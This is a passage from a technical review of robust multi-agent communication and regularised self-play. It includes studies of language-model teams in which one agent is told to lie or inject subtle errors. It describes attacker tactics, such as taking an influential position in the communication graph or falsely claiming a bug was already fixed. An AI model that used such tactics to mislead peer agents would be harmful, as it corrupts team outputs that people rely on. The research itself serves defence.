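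The penalty affects only what honest senders transmit, since an attacker need not use the trained encoder. Even a short message can do a lot of harm. In the message-and-sensor example, a single inverted bit reduced the agent's score to zero. AME relies on the overlap between honest messages, so it may become less effective if compression leads peers to stop repeating one another.

Compression also doesn't necessarily protect against incomplete messages. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies three simulated robots that inspect objects together. They send messages of 32 numbers, of which only the first few may arrive. An ordinary bottleneck produces all 32 numbers at once, so the essential information may be anywhere in the message. The paper's method, AH-VIB,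 produces the numbers one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. During training, it also penalises the sender when cutting a message short lowers the team's expected reward.

When only the first quarter of each message arrived, AH-VIB averaged a return of −0.2, compared with −6.2 for the ordinary bottleneck. Even with complete messages, the ordinary bottleneck averaged −7.3, while two methods without a bottleneck averaged −1.1 and −0.1. These comparisons are rough, since each method had only three training runs and the ordinary bottleneck's results varied widely between episodes. But they suggest that AH-VIB's resilience comes from preparing for short messages rather than from compression alone.

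*CGIBNet* (2021), a method for teams with limited bandwidth, applies the bottleneck to the whole network of links between agents. It cites earlier work in which a bottleneck on graph data made a neural network more resistant to inputs designed to fool it. That work assumed a fixed graph, whereas the links between communicating agents change at every step, so its evidence of robustness does not carry over directly to a team whose members may lie.

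### Noise, loss and lies

Messages can be noisy, lost or deliberately false, and each problem calls for a different response. Noise shifts a message slightly at random, so an agent does best to average many messages, and reading fewer leaves a larger error. If each report has an independent error of about 5 metres, the average of ten has an error of about 1.6 metres, while the average of two has an error of about 3.5 metres. An agent can manage a lost message if it notices the gap and has another source. A false message arrives intact and looks normal.

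*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* deals with loss and delay. Researchers had previously tried dropping random messages in training, or storing earlier messages to fill gaps. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds a model of the channel that predicts which links are working, for example from the distance between two agents. It then changes the team's reward to

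reward + α × I(intact messages; actions) − β × I(damaged messages; actions)

where I is estimated mutual information and α and β are weights. Agents learn to depend more on messages from working links and less on messages from failing ones. This combines the two opposite uses of mutual information in the previous sections, with the state of the link determining which applies. It would be a poor defence against a liar with a good connection, because the model would class the lies as intact and the reward would encourage agents to follow them.

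Losing a few channels can badly hurt a team that depends on them. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a trained StarCraft team in which 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the messages. They trained an adversary to cut the most important channels while cutting as few as possible, then retrained the team against it, after which the team spread its messages more evenly. Across four tasks and two communication methods, they report 48% to 99% more robustness to a learned attack than with rival defences, and better performance without an attack. But their training adversary only silences channels, so the agents get no practice with false messages.

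A defence against false messages also covers lost ones, provided that few are missing. AME's proof allows the attacker to replace a message with anything, including a blank. The proof does not cover slight noise in every channel, because every sample then contains an altered message, but the median may still work well in practice.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

AME also depends on honest peers outnumbering liars. An attacker who falsifies five of ten reports can push even a median of single messages to any value. Sun and colleagues consider an attack on this scale unlikely, because hacking each channel takes resources and hardware faults usually affect only a few. That assumption is reasonable for robots with separate radios and different software. If the robots share a relay or a security flaw, an attacker who breaks one channel may be able to break them all.

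Adding honest agents helps when the number of attackers is fixed. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that share their neural networks' internal representations. A single false message that looked normal could severely degrade performance, but the effect weakened as honest agents joined. New agents help only if they have information of their own. Ten drones that navigate by the same faulty map add nothing to one another's reports, and all 45 pairs of their messages may support the same wrong turn. AME's condition would still hold by the widest possible margin, because it counts altered messages and there are none.

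An attacker could create a shared mistake deliberately. Suppose it deceives three honest drones, for example with a decoy target, and they report what they saw. Their messages are honest and unaltered, so they do not count towards C, but with k = 2 at least one of them appears in 24 of the 45 samples.

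## Teams of language models with fewer links

Developers often have several language models work on a problem together so that each can catch the others' mistakes. In a typical team, every model first answers the question alone. It then reads some of the others' answers and reasons, answers again, and repeats this for a few rounds. At the end, the team votes or one last model writes the answer. Researchers test how easily one bad member can mislead such a team by instructing a model to argue for wrong answers, or by inserting errors into its messages, and comparing the team's accuracy with that of a team with no such member.

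In a communication graph, an arrow from agent i to agent j means that i's output goes into j's prompt. If every agent reads every other agent, n agents send n(n − 1) messages per round, or 30 for a team of six. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) defines a sparse team as one in which each agent reads at most k others. With k = 2, six agents send at most 12 messages per round. A fixed graph filters messages by sender, so an attacker can't get past it by writing more persuasively.

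Researchers disagree about whether fewer links make a team safer. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) associates more links with greater robustness, while *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from its experiments that less connected teams are safer. The answer depends largely on whether agents use the links to share opinions about a question they can all see, or to pass on work that other agents need.

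### A vote among three agents

Suppose three agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If one of the three agents always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are. This happens 0.8² = 64% of the time, which is worse than a single honest agent's 80%. A team of five that includes one such agent is still right 82% of the time, and a team of seven 90%.

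These figures assume that the agents make mistakes independently. If the three honest agents always made the same mistakes, their vote would be right 80% of the time, no more often than any one of them. Agents that read each other's answers before voting may come to share mistakes. Reading also lets a liar affect the result beyond its own vote. If each honest agent drops a correct answer 11.2% of the time after reading the liar's answer, it is right 71% of the time, and the team of three falls from 64% to about 50%.

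### How often a model gives up a correct answer

The 11.2% figure comes from *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026). They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released from 2023 to 2026. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading answers the researchers had scripted for its peers. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that models changed to the peers' wrong answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPQA is a harder multiple-choice test in science, and SimpleQA asks factual questions without offering options.

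| What the model reads | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers with the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same four, claiming to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same four, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Reading one wrong peer instead of four halves the damage on MMLU and reduces it by a third or more on the other tests. Hiding the peers' reasons would help little, since a one-line reason adds at most about three points. Hiding their confidence could hurt, because the models followed peers less often when those peers claimed to be certain.

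Hiding who the peers are has mixed effects. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. The groups were AI and human, different model families, or "blue" and "green". The meaningless colour labels had the largest effect, with models adopting the answer of peers labelled with the other colour only 4.2% of the time.

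Removing the labels would therefore stop an attacker from gaining influence by posing as one of the model's own kind, but it would also remove models' caution towards outsiders. That caution may not be worth keeping, because when one outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the model followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time. Asking models to reason before answering worked better than either choice of label, halving the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removing most of the differences between groups.

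A model that ignores its peers also misses their corrections. Hussain and Nielbo had four peers agree on the right answer to questions a model had got wrong, and the model switched to their answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 94.3% on SimpleQA. By contrast, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong peers mislead models more effectively than right peers correct them, so which effect is stronger probably varies with the models and questions.

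The MMLU rates roughly indicate when hiding all peers from an agent would improve its accuracy. For an agent that is right 80% of the time alone, four wrong peers lower its accuracy to about 60%, while four right ones raise it to about 92%. If the peers' mistakes are independent of the agent's, reading their answers helps on average when they are right more than about 63% of the time. Honest peers should usually be right that often on MMLU, but models often fail on the same questions, which makes their agreement less useful.

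Instructions to resist peer pressure involve the same trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, and none made models better at rejecting peers' wrong answers without making them worse at accepting right ones. With Reflection, the strongest published prompt, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Reasoning before answering improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects such as mathematics where a model could work out the answer itself. In those subjects, reasoning gave the model a source of information that didn't depend on its peers, like the sensor in the opening section's example.

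### Removing links from a team that shares one question

These experiments changed what a single model read. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, removed links from whole teams, mainly to save money. Their method, AgentPrune, works as follows:

1. It gives every link a weight. Some links connect agents within a round, and others carry answers from one round to the next.
2. The team answers a few training questions, usually five or ten, with different sets of links switched on. The weights of links that appear in successful attempts go up.
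3. A further penalty favours simple patterns of links over irregular ones, on the theory that this removes noisy or malicious messages.
4. AgentPrune deletes the links with the lowest weights and keeps the remaining graph for all later questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested pruning on MMLU with five GPT-4 agents, then told one agent, chosen at random, to lie and try to mislead the others. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.4% with the full graph, and from 84.7% to 83.9% with the pruned graph. Pruning reduced the loss from 4.7 points to 0.8 without lowering accuracy when no agent was told to lie.

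This is the most favourable result for fewer links, but the number of links may not explain it. If the liar was already in the team while AgentPrune trained the weights, the method could have learned to cut that agent's links. It would then belong with the methods that infer who is unreliable, such as *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to detect anomalies in a team's messages and change its links in response. If the liar joined afterwards, the benefit must come from the graph itself, and should depend on which agent is the liar.

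### Where the attacker sits

NetSafe compares graphs of different shapes. Yu and colleagues put five honest agents and one attacker, all running GPT-4o-mini, through ten rounds of discussion. They told the attacker to defend a wrong answer and explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken. In one discussion with two attackers, an honest agent began by accepting that energy cannot be created or destroyed. By the fourth round, it had rejected the statement as misleading for not mentioning that energy can change form.

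The table gives the average accuracy of the five honest agents before discussion and in the tenth round. The tasks were true-or-false facts, common-sense questions and school mathematics. The positions shown match Yu and colleagues' measurements of how central the attacker is.

| Shape and attacker's position | Honest agents that read the attacker | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
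| Chain, at one end | 1 | 93% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 87% → 84% |
| Cycle, anywhere | 2 | 94% → 78% | 64% → 61% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree, at the root | 2 | 94% → 75% | 63% → 57% | 88% → 83% |
| Star, at the hub | 5 | 95% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 87% → 85% |
| Complete graph, anywhere | 5 | 94% → 80% | 64% → 58% | 87% → 86% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that lower connectivity is safer, because the chain did best on two tasks and the star worst. But the attacker had the weakest position in the chain and the strongest in the star. Comparing the cycle with the complete graph is fairer, because all positions within each are equivalent. The cycle did about three points better on common sense and two points worse on the other tasks. Differences this small could easily be chance, because each figure is an average of only three runs.

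Comparing the star with the complete graph suggests that some links protect a team. The measurements for the star match a graph in which the outer agents also form a ring, so each outer agent reads the attacker and two honest neighbours. In the complete graph, each honest agent reads the attacker and four honest agents. The complete graph differs only in having five more links, all between honest agents, and its accuracy was 14 points higher on facts, 5 on common sense and 1 on mathematics. The attacker's share of what each agent reads may therefore matter more than the total number of links.

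The liar's position could also explain a result from the AgentPrune experiments, in which attacks lowered the accuracy of a chain by up to 20.8%. The last agent in that chain gives the team's answer. If the randomly chosen liar is equally likely to be any of the five agents, it is the last one a fifth of the time. A chain that is normally right 82% of the time would then lose about 16 percentage points, even if the liar did no harm in any other position.

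### When the links carry the work

In these experiments, every agent sees the whole question, so an agent can answer it without reading any other agent's output. Many teams instead divide the work. For example, one agent writes a plan, another turns it into code and a third tests the code. Cutting a link in such a team can leave an agent without the plan or code it needs.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's role so that the agent made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents exchange messages in both directions.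 It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where some agents work together under another agent.

Linear teams therefore did worst here, although a chain did best on two of Yu and colleagues' tasks. A faulty programmer in a linear team supplies the only version of the code, whereas a hierarchical team often has a judge that sees several answers. But the study tested only two systems of each structure, and these also differed in their prompts, roles and sizes. One of the flat systems had just two agents, so it provides little evidence about large teams in which every agent reads all the others' messages.

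Huang and colleagues tested a team of programming agents linked in a line, where a faulty coder lowered the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling the agents to challenge one another's work and adding an inspector to read and correct every message raised the share to 75.0%. In some systems, inserting errors even improved the results, because an obvious mistake prompted a review that also caught older ones. An agent that reads less has fewer chances to start such a review.

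In the clearest case of lost information, from *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), one agent produces evidence that later agents need, and a fault then affects a message. Sequential and hierarchical teams, which had only one route for the evidence, succeeded in 3.3% and 3.2% of faulty runs. Flat teams had a second, direct route and succeeded in 53.0%. The extra route helped only if the fault occurred after the two routes had split; otherwise both carried the same damaged information. The paper tested communication faults rather than lies, but an attacker who controlled the only route could do at least as much damage.

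### Why removing links might help

Fewer links give a wrong answer fewer ways to spread. NetSafe offers some support for this because it measures each honest agent's accuracy individually, without a vote. When the agents were linked in a chain, four of the five honest agents could receive the attacker's argument only through another honest agent, and the team lost relatively little accuracy.

Keeping agents' answers independent has a separate benefit, but only when the team combines the answers. In NetSafe's test on facts, honest agents were right about 94% of the time before they talked. If their mistakes were independent, an immediate vote by all six agents would have been right about 97% of the time, even with the attacker voting. After ten rounds of discussion, the honest agents' average accuracy was between 67% and 84%. Voting before the discussion would probably have been a better defence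 on this task than any of the five graphs. It would also have needed less computation, though it would have lost any corrections the agents could have made during the discussion. The ablated message ensemble in the previous section uses votes in a similar way, but within a single agent.

A shorter prompt may also help because it contains less to distract the model. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% to 30% of the links at random from a team of four GPT-3.5 agents, accuracy on MMLU rose by up to 2.8%. None of the agents was lying, so the gain must have come from less distraction, more independence or chance. Replacing some peers' messages with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these explanations, because accuracy should stay low if distraction is the problem and recover if the peers' wrong opinions are.

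### Attacks that take the graph into account

None of the three studies of team structure adapted its attack to defeat a team with fewer links. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to lie were the same for every team. Yu and colleagues' attackers answered the other agents' arguments, but their instructions did not change with the shape of the graph. Huang and colleagues adapted the faulty agent's instructions to its role, but not to the team's links.

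An attacker who knew the graph would first choose a more influential position. In one of AgentPrune's pruned graphs for MMLU, an agent called the knowledge expert kept many outgoing links, while the critic mostly received messages. Pruning made the knowledge expert a more valuable target, because the other agents had fewer sources to check its claims against. A liar placed at random would be the knowledge expert only a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that position matters. In two programming systems, a faulty agent that gave instructions did more damage than one that carried them out. For example, one of the systems solved 22.0% of problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer.

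The attacker could also change what it writes. Huang and colleagues found that a comment claiming someone had already corrected a bug could lead agents in all six systems to accept faulty code. In a pruned team, fewer agents would read the code itself and have a chance to notice the fault.

The three studies used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models that reason before answering may be harder to persuade. The effects of team design may also not carry over to other tasks. *Architecture matters for multi-agent security* reports that the same design choices helped in some environments and hurt in others, for reasons its researchers could not fully explain. A developer would therefore need to test the actual team with the attacker in each position in turn, and judge the graph by its worst result.

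## Self-play with a pull toward a reference policy

Masking, message filtering and sparse teams reduce what reaches an agent. Another defence lets the agent see everything but penalises it for moving away from a reference policy, such as random play, its own earlier play or human play. Researchers use this method mostly in self-play, for competitive games with hidden information such as poker and Stratego. It has guarantees that masking lacks, but the most useful ones hold only when two players have exactly opposite interests.

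At each decision, a player with policy π and reference policy ρ maximises

expected payoff − τ·D(π‖ρ)

where D is the KL divergence and τ, the temperature, is the price of each unit of it. This section uses natural logarithms, as most of this research does, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. If q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

ρ(a)·e^(q(a)/τ)

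As τ falls towards zero, the player takes the best action, and as τ grows, it copies the reference policy. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this penalty to make simulated market participants behave more like people. The reference policies can include rules of thumb, biases towards certain actions, or averages of past decisions. Evans and Ganesh apply the penalty during training because agents that train with perfect opponents and become noisy only afterwards never learn to respond to one another's mistakes.

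The penalty still lets a co-agent influence the player, whereas the masked runner could not react to its opponent's position at all. With two actions, the odds of taking the first are the reference odds multiplied by e^((q₁−q₂)/τ). If a co-agent's behaviour raises q₁−q₂ by 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. The player therefore reacts more strongly when the difference in value between its actions seems larger.

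An information penalty is a special case in which the reference is the policy's own average behaviour. The reference therefore changes as the agent learns, which affects how much protection the penalty gives.

### The adversary behind the penalty

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that an agent with a KL penalty acts as if an imaginary adversary could change its rewards. Their adversary can make any change but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the reduction in reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extended the idea to other penalties on the agent's policy and to decisions over many steps. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replaced the adversary's penalty with a fixed set of permitted changes, which makes the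 guarantee easier to check.

Suppose the adversary lowers the reward for action a by c(a), where a negative c(a) raises it. It knows the agent's policy, and its changes must satisfy

Σ ρ(a)·e^(c(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The adversary can therefore lower some rewards only if it raises others. To see how much it can take from the agent, compare its average reduction with the penalty:

Σ π(a)·c(a)/τ − D(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a)·log[ρ(a)·e^(c(a)/τ) / π(a)] ≤ log Σ ρ(a)·e^(c(a)/τ) ≤ 0

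The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore take at most τ·D(π‖ρ), which is exactly the penalty. It takes the full amount by choosing c(a) = τ·log[π(a)/ρ(a)], so

penalised payoff = payoff under the worst permitted change in rewards

The policy that maximises one side also maximises the other.

For example, let two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, with a uniform reference and τ = 1:

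| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Worst-case reduction | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| Reward after the reduction | 0.620 | 0.620 |

The adversary makes both actions equally good, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. Ortega and Lee point out that players in a game-theoretic equilibrium are likewise indifferent between their actions.

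Without the adversary, the penalised agent earns 0.731, while an agent that always took the first action would earn 1. But the adversary could lower the latter's reward to about 0.307 by raising the reward for the second action, which that agent never takes. The penalised agent therefore earns 0.269 less without the adversary, but 0.313 more in the worst permitted case.

The same trade-off appears in tasks with many steps. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent on a grid to reach a goal worth a reward of 5 while avoiding water, which reduced its reward by 1 per step. The imaginary adversary lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised it for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy protected the agent against larger changes but lowered the payoff it could guarantee.

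### Changes outside the permitted set

Suppose that a real co-agent lowers the first reward by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The left side of the constraint is then 0.5·e² + 0.5 = 4.19, which is above the limit of 1, so the guarantee does not apply. The agent's expected reward is −0.731 instead of the guaranteed 0.620. Raising the second reward could not satisfy the constraint, because the reduction to the first reward alone contributes 3.69.

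The set excludes any adversary that only lowers rewards. Lowering the first reward by 0.1 gives 1.05, which is already over the limit. The agent still earns 0.658 in that case, more than the guaranteed 0.620, but its payoff falls below the guarantee once the reduction exceeds about 0.15.

The guarantee therefore suits some games better than others. When an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays paper more often, rock becomes worse but scissors becomes better, which offsets some of the harm. A teammate that turns hostile may make every action worse, and the set does not cover that case.

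The reference also determines which actions the agent protects. The adversary can lower the reward for action a by at most τ·log(1/ρ(a)). If the reference is the agent's own average behaviour and the agent always takes action a, ρ(a) is 1 and the limit is zero. An information penalty such as MIR3's therefore gives no protection to a pair of robots that always turn left.

With a uniform reference, treating the penalty as a bonus for randomness leaves the policy unchanged but can overstate the guarantee. In the two-action example, the bonus adds log 2, or 0.693, to the agent's score, bringing it to 1.313, which is more than the reward for either action. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, as a guarantee, this higher score covers only changes that raise rewards. They recommend using the KL penalty to analyse robustness instead.

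### Games with uncertain payoffs

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine their rewards and the next state. A robust Markov game adds uncertainty about the rewards or the transitions between states, and each player judges a policy by the worst case it considers possible. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that finding an equilibrium in a robust game with uncertain rewards is equivalent to finding one in a suitable game with penalties.

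The penalty is the most a player could lose through errors in the payoffs. For example, suppose a two-player payoff table contains errors whose squares add up to at most α². The player's greatest expected loss is then

α × √(sum of its squared action probabilities) × √(sum of the opponent's squared action probabilities)

The sum is 1 for a player that always takes one action and 1/4 for a player that picks among four actions with equal probability, which halves its possible loss. Randomising helps because the worst errors can't all fall on the action the player takes.

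McMahan and colleagues give a similar result for KL penalties and randomness bonuses, but the set of possible rewards then depends on how often the player takes each action. This makes the result less useful as a guarantee, because changing the policy also changes the rewards it is supposed to withstand. The interval they print for the randomness bonus has the wrong sign, so it allows rewards to fall, which would turn the bonus into a penalty on randomness. With the sign corrected, rewards can only rise, as Brekelmans and colleagues found.

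Preparing for uncertainty can also make a simple game much harder to solve. Efficient algorithms can find an equilibrium of a one-shot zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But if the payoffs are uncertain, each player prepares for a different worst case, so their worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust equilibrium can then be as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. If the penalty splits into a separate part for each player, as the KL penalty does, the problem becomes zero-sum again and efficient methods work.

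All these results concern errors in the rewards or transitions. Each player still assumes that the others follow their equilibrium policies, so the results do not directly cover a co-agent that departs from its equilibrium policy.

### Why self-play goes round in circles

Ordinary self-play can fail even when the payoffs are certain. In games like rock-paper-scissors, each player can keep switching to beat the other's latest policy without settling. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), such cycles can cause self-play to produce a policy that loses as badly as possible to an opponent playing the best response to it.

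A small game shows how a penalty stops this. One player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the first pays the second x times y. At equilibrium, both numbers are zero. Suppose each player repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that improves its payoff, with a step size of 0.1. The pair (x, y) spirals slowly away from (0, 0), and after 100 steps it is 1.6 times as far away as at the start. If each player also pays a penalty of 0.05 times the square of its own number, the pair spirals inwards, and after 100 steps its distance from (0, 0) is 61% of what it was at the start.

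Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each update, a player chooses the policy that maximises

expected payoff − τ·D(new policy‖reference) − (1/η)·D(new policy‖current policy)

The first penalty pulls the player's policy towards the reference policy, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. The second keeps the player's policy from changing too much at once, and η is the step size. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games where each player makes one choice, the policies approach equilibrium exponentially fast if the steps are small enough. Their result also covers games with several decisions if the algorithm represents each player's policy as a plan for the whole game.

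A low temperature τ slows learning. The largest step size the proof allows is proportional to τ, and so is the progress from a step of a given size. Halving the temperature can therefore require about four times as many steps.

### How much exploitability remains

With a uniform reference policy, the players' policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium. Each player still makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely, and every player's policy accounts for the others' mistakes.

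For a one-shot game, the definition gives a limit on how much a player could gain by changing its policy. Let π be the player's policy at this equilibrium, q(a) the payoff of each action against the others, and a* the best action. The player maximises its average payoff plus τ times the entropy of its policy. Always taking a* has an entropy of zero and cannot score higher, so

q(a*) ≤ Σ π(a)·q(a) + τ·H(π)

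Rearranging this and using the fact that the entropy of |A| actions is at most log|A| gives

gain from deviating = q(a*) − Σ π(a)·q(a) ≤ τ·log|A|

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is at most the sum of this limit for both players. The player's payoff at the regularised equilibrium may be below the true equilibrium payoff by as much as the player could gain by changing policy, and the opponent can lower it further by up to the amount the opponent could gain by changing policy.

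The actual exploitability may be much lower. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob pays Ann 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Without a penalty, Ann should show heads a quarter of the time, which guarantees her an average of 0.75. Solving the game with a uniform reference gives these results:

| Temperature | Ann shows heads | Her payoff against the worst opponent | Exploitability | Limit on exploitability |
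|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.39 |

At a temperature of 1, Ann is slightly more exploitable than if she tossed a coin, which would guarantee her 0.50. A high temperature makes learning stable, but the policy it produces can be worse than the reference.

The limit also becomes less useful in long games. If a player makes T decisions with |A| actions available each time, the limit on its gain can be as high as T·τ·log|A|. Over 300 moves with 20 options each, this comes to about 900τ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a player can never gain more than 2, so the limit is informative only if τ is below about 0.002.

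Gradually lowering the temperature during training can reduce the remaining exploitability, as can periodically making the current policy the new reference. Once the policy matches its reference, the penalty disappears, so if further training leaves the policy unchanged, every action it takes must be equally good. Sokota and colleagues found that both approaches work in small games, but *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that neither has a proof of convergence for magnetic mirror descent. If the reference stays uniform and the temperature stays above zero, some exploitability usually remains. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because uniform play is already the equilibrium.

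### Measured exploitability

Sokota and colleagues first tested magnetic mirror descent on games small enough to solve exactly, including Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a version of liar's dice. They compared it with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for poker that adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have been. With a falling temperature or a moving reference, magnetic mirror descent did about as well as CFR or better, though CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier method with a similar penalty had reached that level after 200,000.

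They then trained neural networks on two larger games in which players cannot see each other's moves, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a three-by-three version of Hex. They trained a new opponent against each finished policy for 10 million steps, the same kind of adaptive attack that Gleave and colleagues used against the simulated runner. Magnetic mirror descent was much less exploitable than neural fictitious self-play or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Training PPO for longer did not reliably make it less exploitable.

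But the researchers had tuned only magnetic mirror descent and used the default settings for the other methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* tests whether a well-tuned PPO would do just as well. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO limits the size of each update and can include a bonus for randomness.

The 2025 comparison covers games of the same kind, with millions of situations in which a player must choose an action, and measures exploitability exactly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that the researchers solved for the best possible opponent of each learned policy. No later attack could therefore do more damage to the same policy.

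With suitable settings, PPO and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability. Neural fictitious self-play failed to outperform them, and so did three other specialised methods:

- PSRO builds up a population of policies, each trained against a mixture of the earlier ones.
- ESCHER is a neural-network method based on CFR.
- R-NaD pulls self-play towards a reference that changes over time.

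The exact form of the penalty may therefore matter less than using some regularisation, small updates and well-chosen settings. The comparison does not show that a pull towards a reference is enough on its own, because the successful algorithms combine all three.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights, so players must bluff and avoid revealing too much. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash with R-NaD. The training repeats these steps:

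1. Fix a reference policy for each player.
2. Change the rewards so that each player pays its opponent for departing from its own reference. As *NashDreamer* notes, this keeps the game zero-sum.
3. Train both players by self-play until their policies settle.
4. Use the new policies as the next references.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players on an online platform. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025) reports a much stronger program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The paper's lead author, Samuel Sokota, led the work on magnetic mirror descent.

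These results show that self-play can produce strong policies in a very large game with hidden information, but they do not measure how exploitable those policies are. Stratego is far too large to calculate the best possible opponent, and human experts do not spend millions of games looking for a weakness in one program. KataGo was also superhuman, but it lost to trained adversaries. The Stratego programs may be harder to exploit because, unlike KataGo, they trained with this kind of pull towards a reference, but only a strong adaptive attack on the frozen programs could test that.

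### When the other player is not an opponent

A co-agent that is not a strict opponent may be willing to harm itself as well as the agent. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each chooses left or right. Each earns 1 if they choose the same side and loses 10 if they choose different sides. Always choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is always choosing right.

With a uniform reference and a temperature of 1, self-play can settle very close to either equilibrium. Neither driver can then gain much by changing sides, so the limit on each driver's own gain holds. But if one driver malfunctions and chooses the other side, both lose 10. The limit does not protect either driver from this, because the one who causes the crash also loses.

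The same thing can happen between two healthy drivers that trained separately. If one learned to choose left and the other right, they crash every time they meet, although each did well in self-play. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player that uses its policy from one equilibrium against an opponent's policy from another still gets the equilibrium payoff.

A high temperature does not solve this problem. Above 5.5, the drivers' game has only one regularised equilibrium, so separately trained drivers always learn the same policy. But that policy is to choose at random, so they crash half the time and get an average payoff of −4.5.

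A better reference can help. If local drivers choose left 90% of the time, training can start new drivers from that custom and penalise departures from it. At a temperature of 1, self-play then settles on left. The reference only needs to guide learning towards the equilibrium that the other drivers already use, and doesn't have to specify the best policy in detail.

### Playing Diplomacy with strangers

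The board game Diplomacy has this problem on a larger scale. Seven players each control a European power. A power usually cannot win alone, so players must support one another's moves even though only one of them can win outright. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents by self-play without human games. Their agent was superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy. In the full game, an agent trained this way played incompatibly with agents trained on human games. They concluded that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that self-play alone may not be enough to play it well with people.

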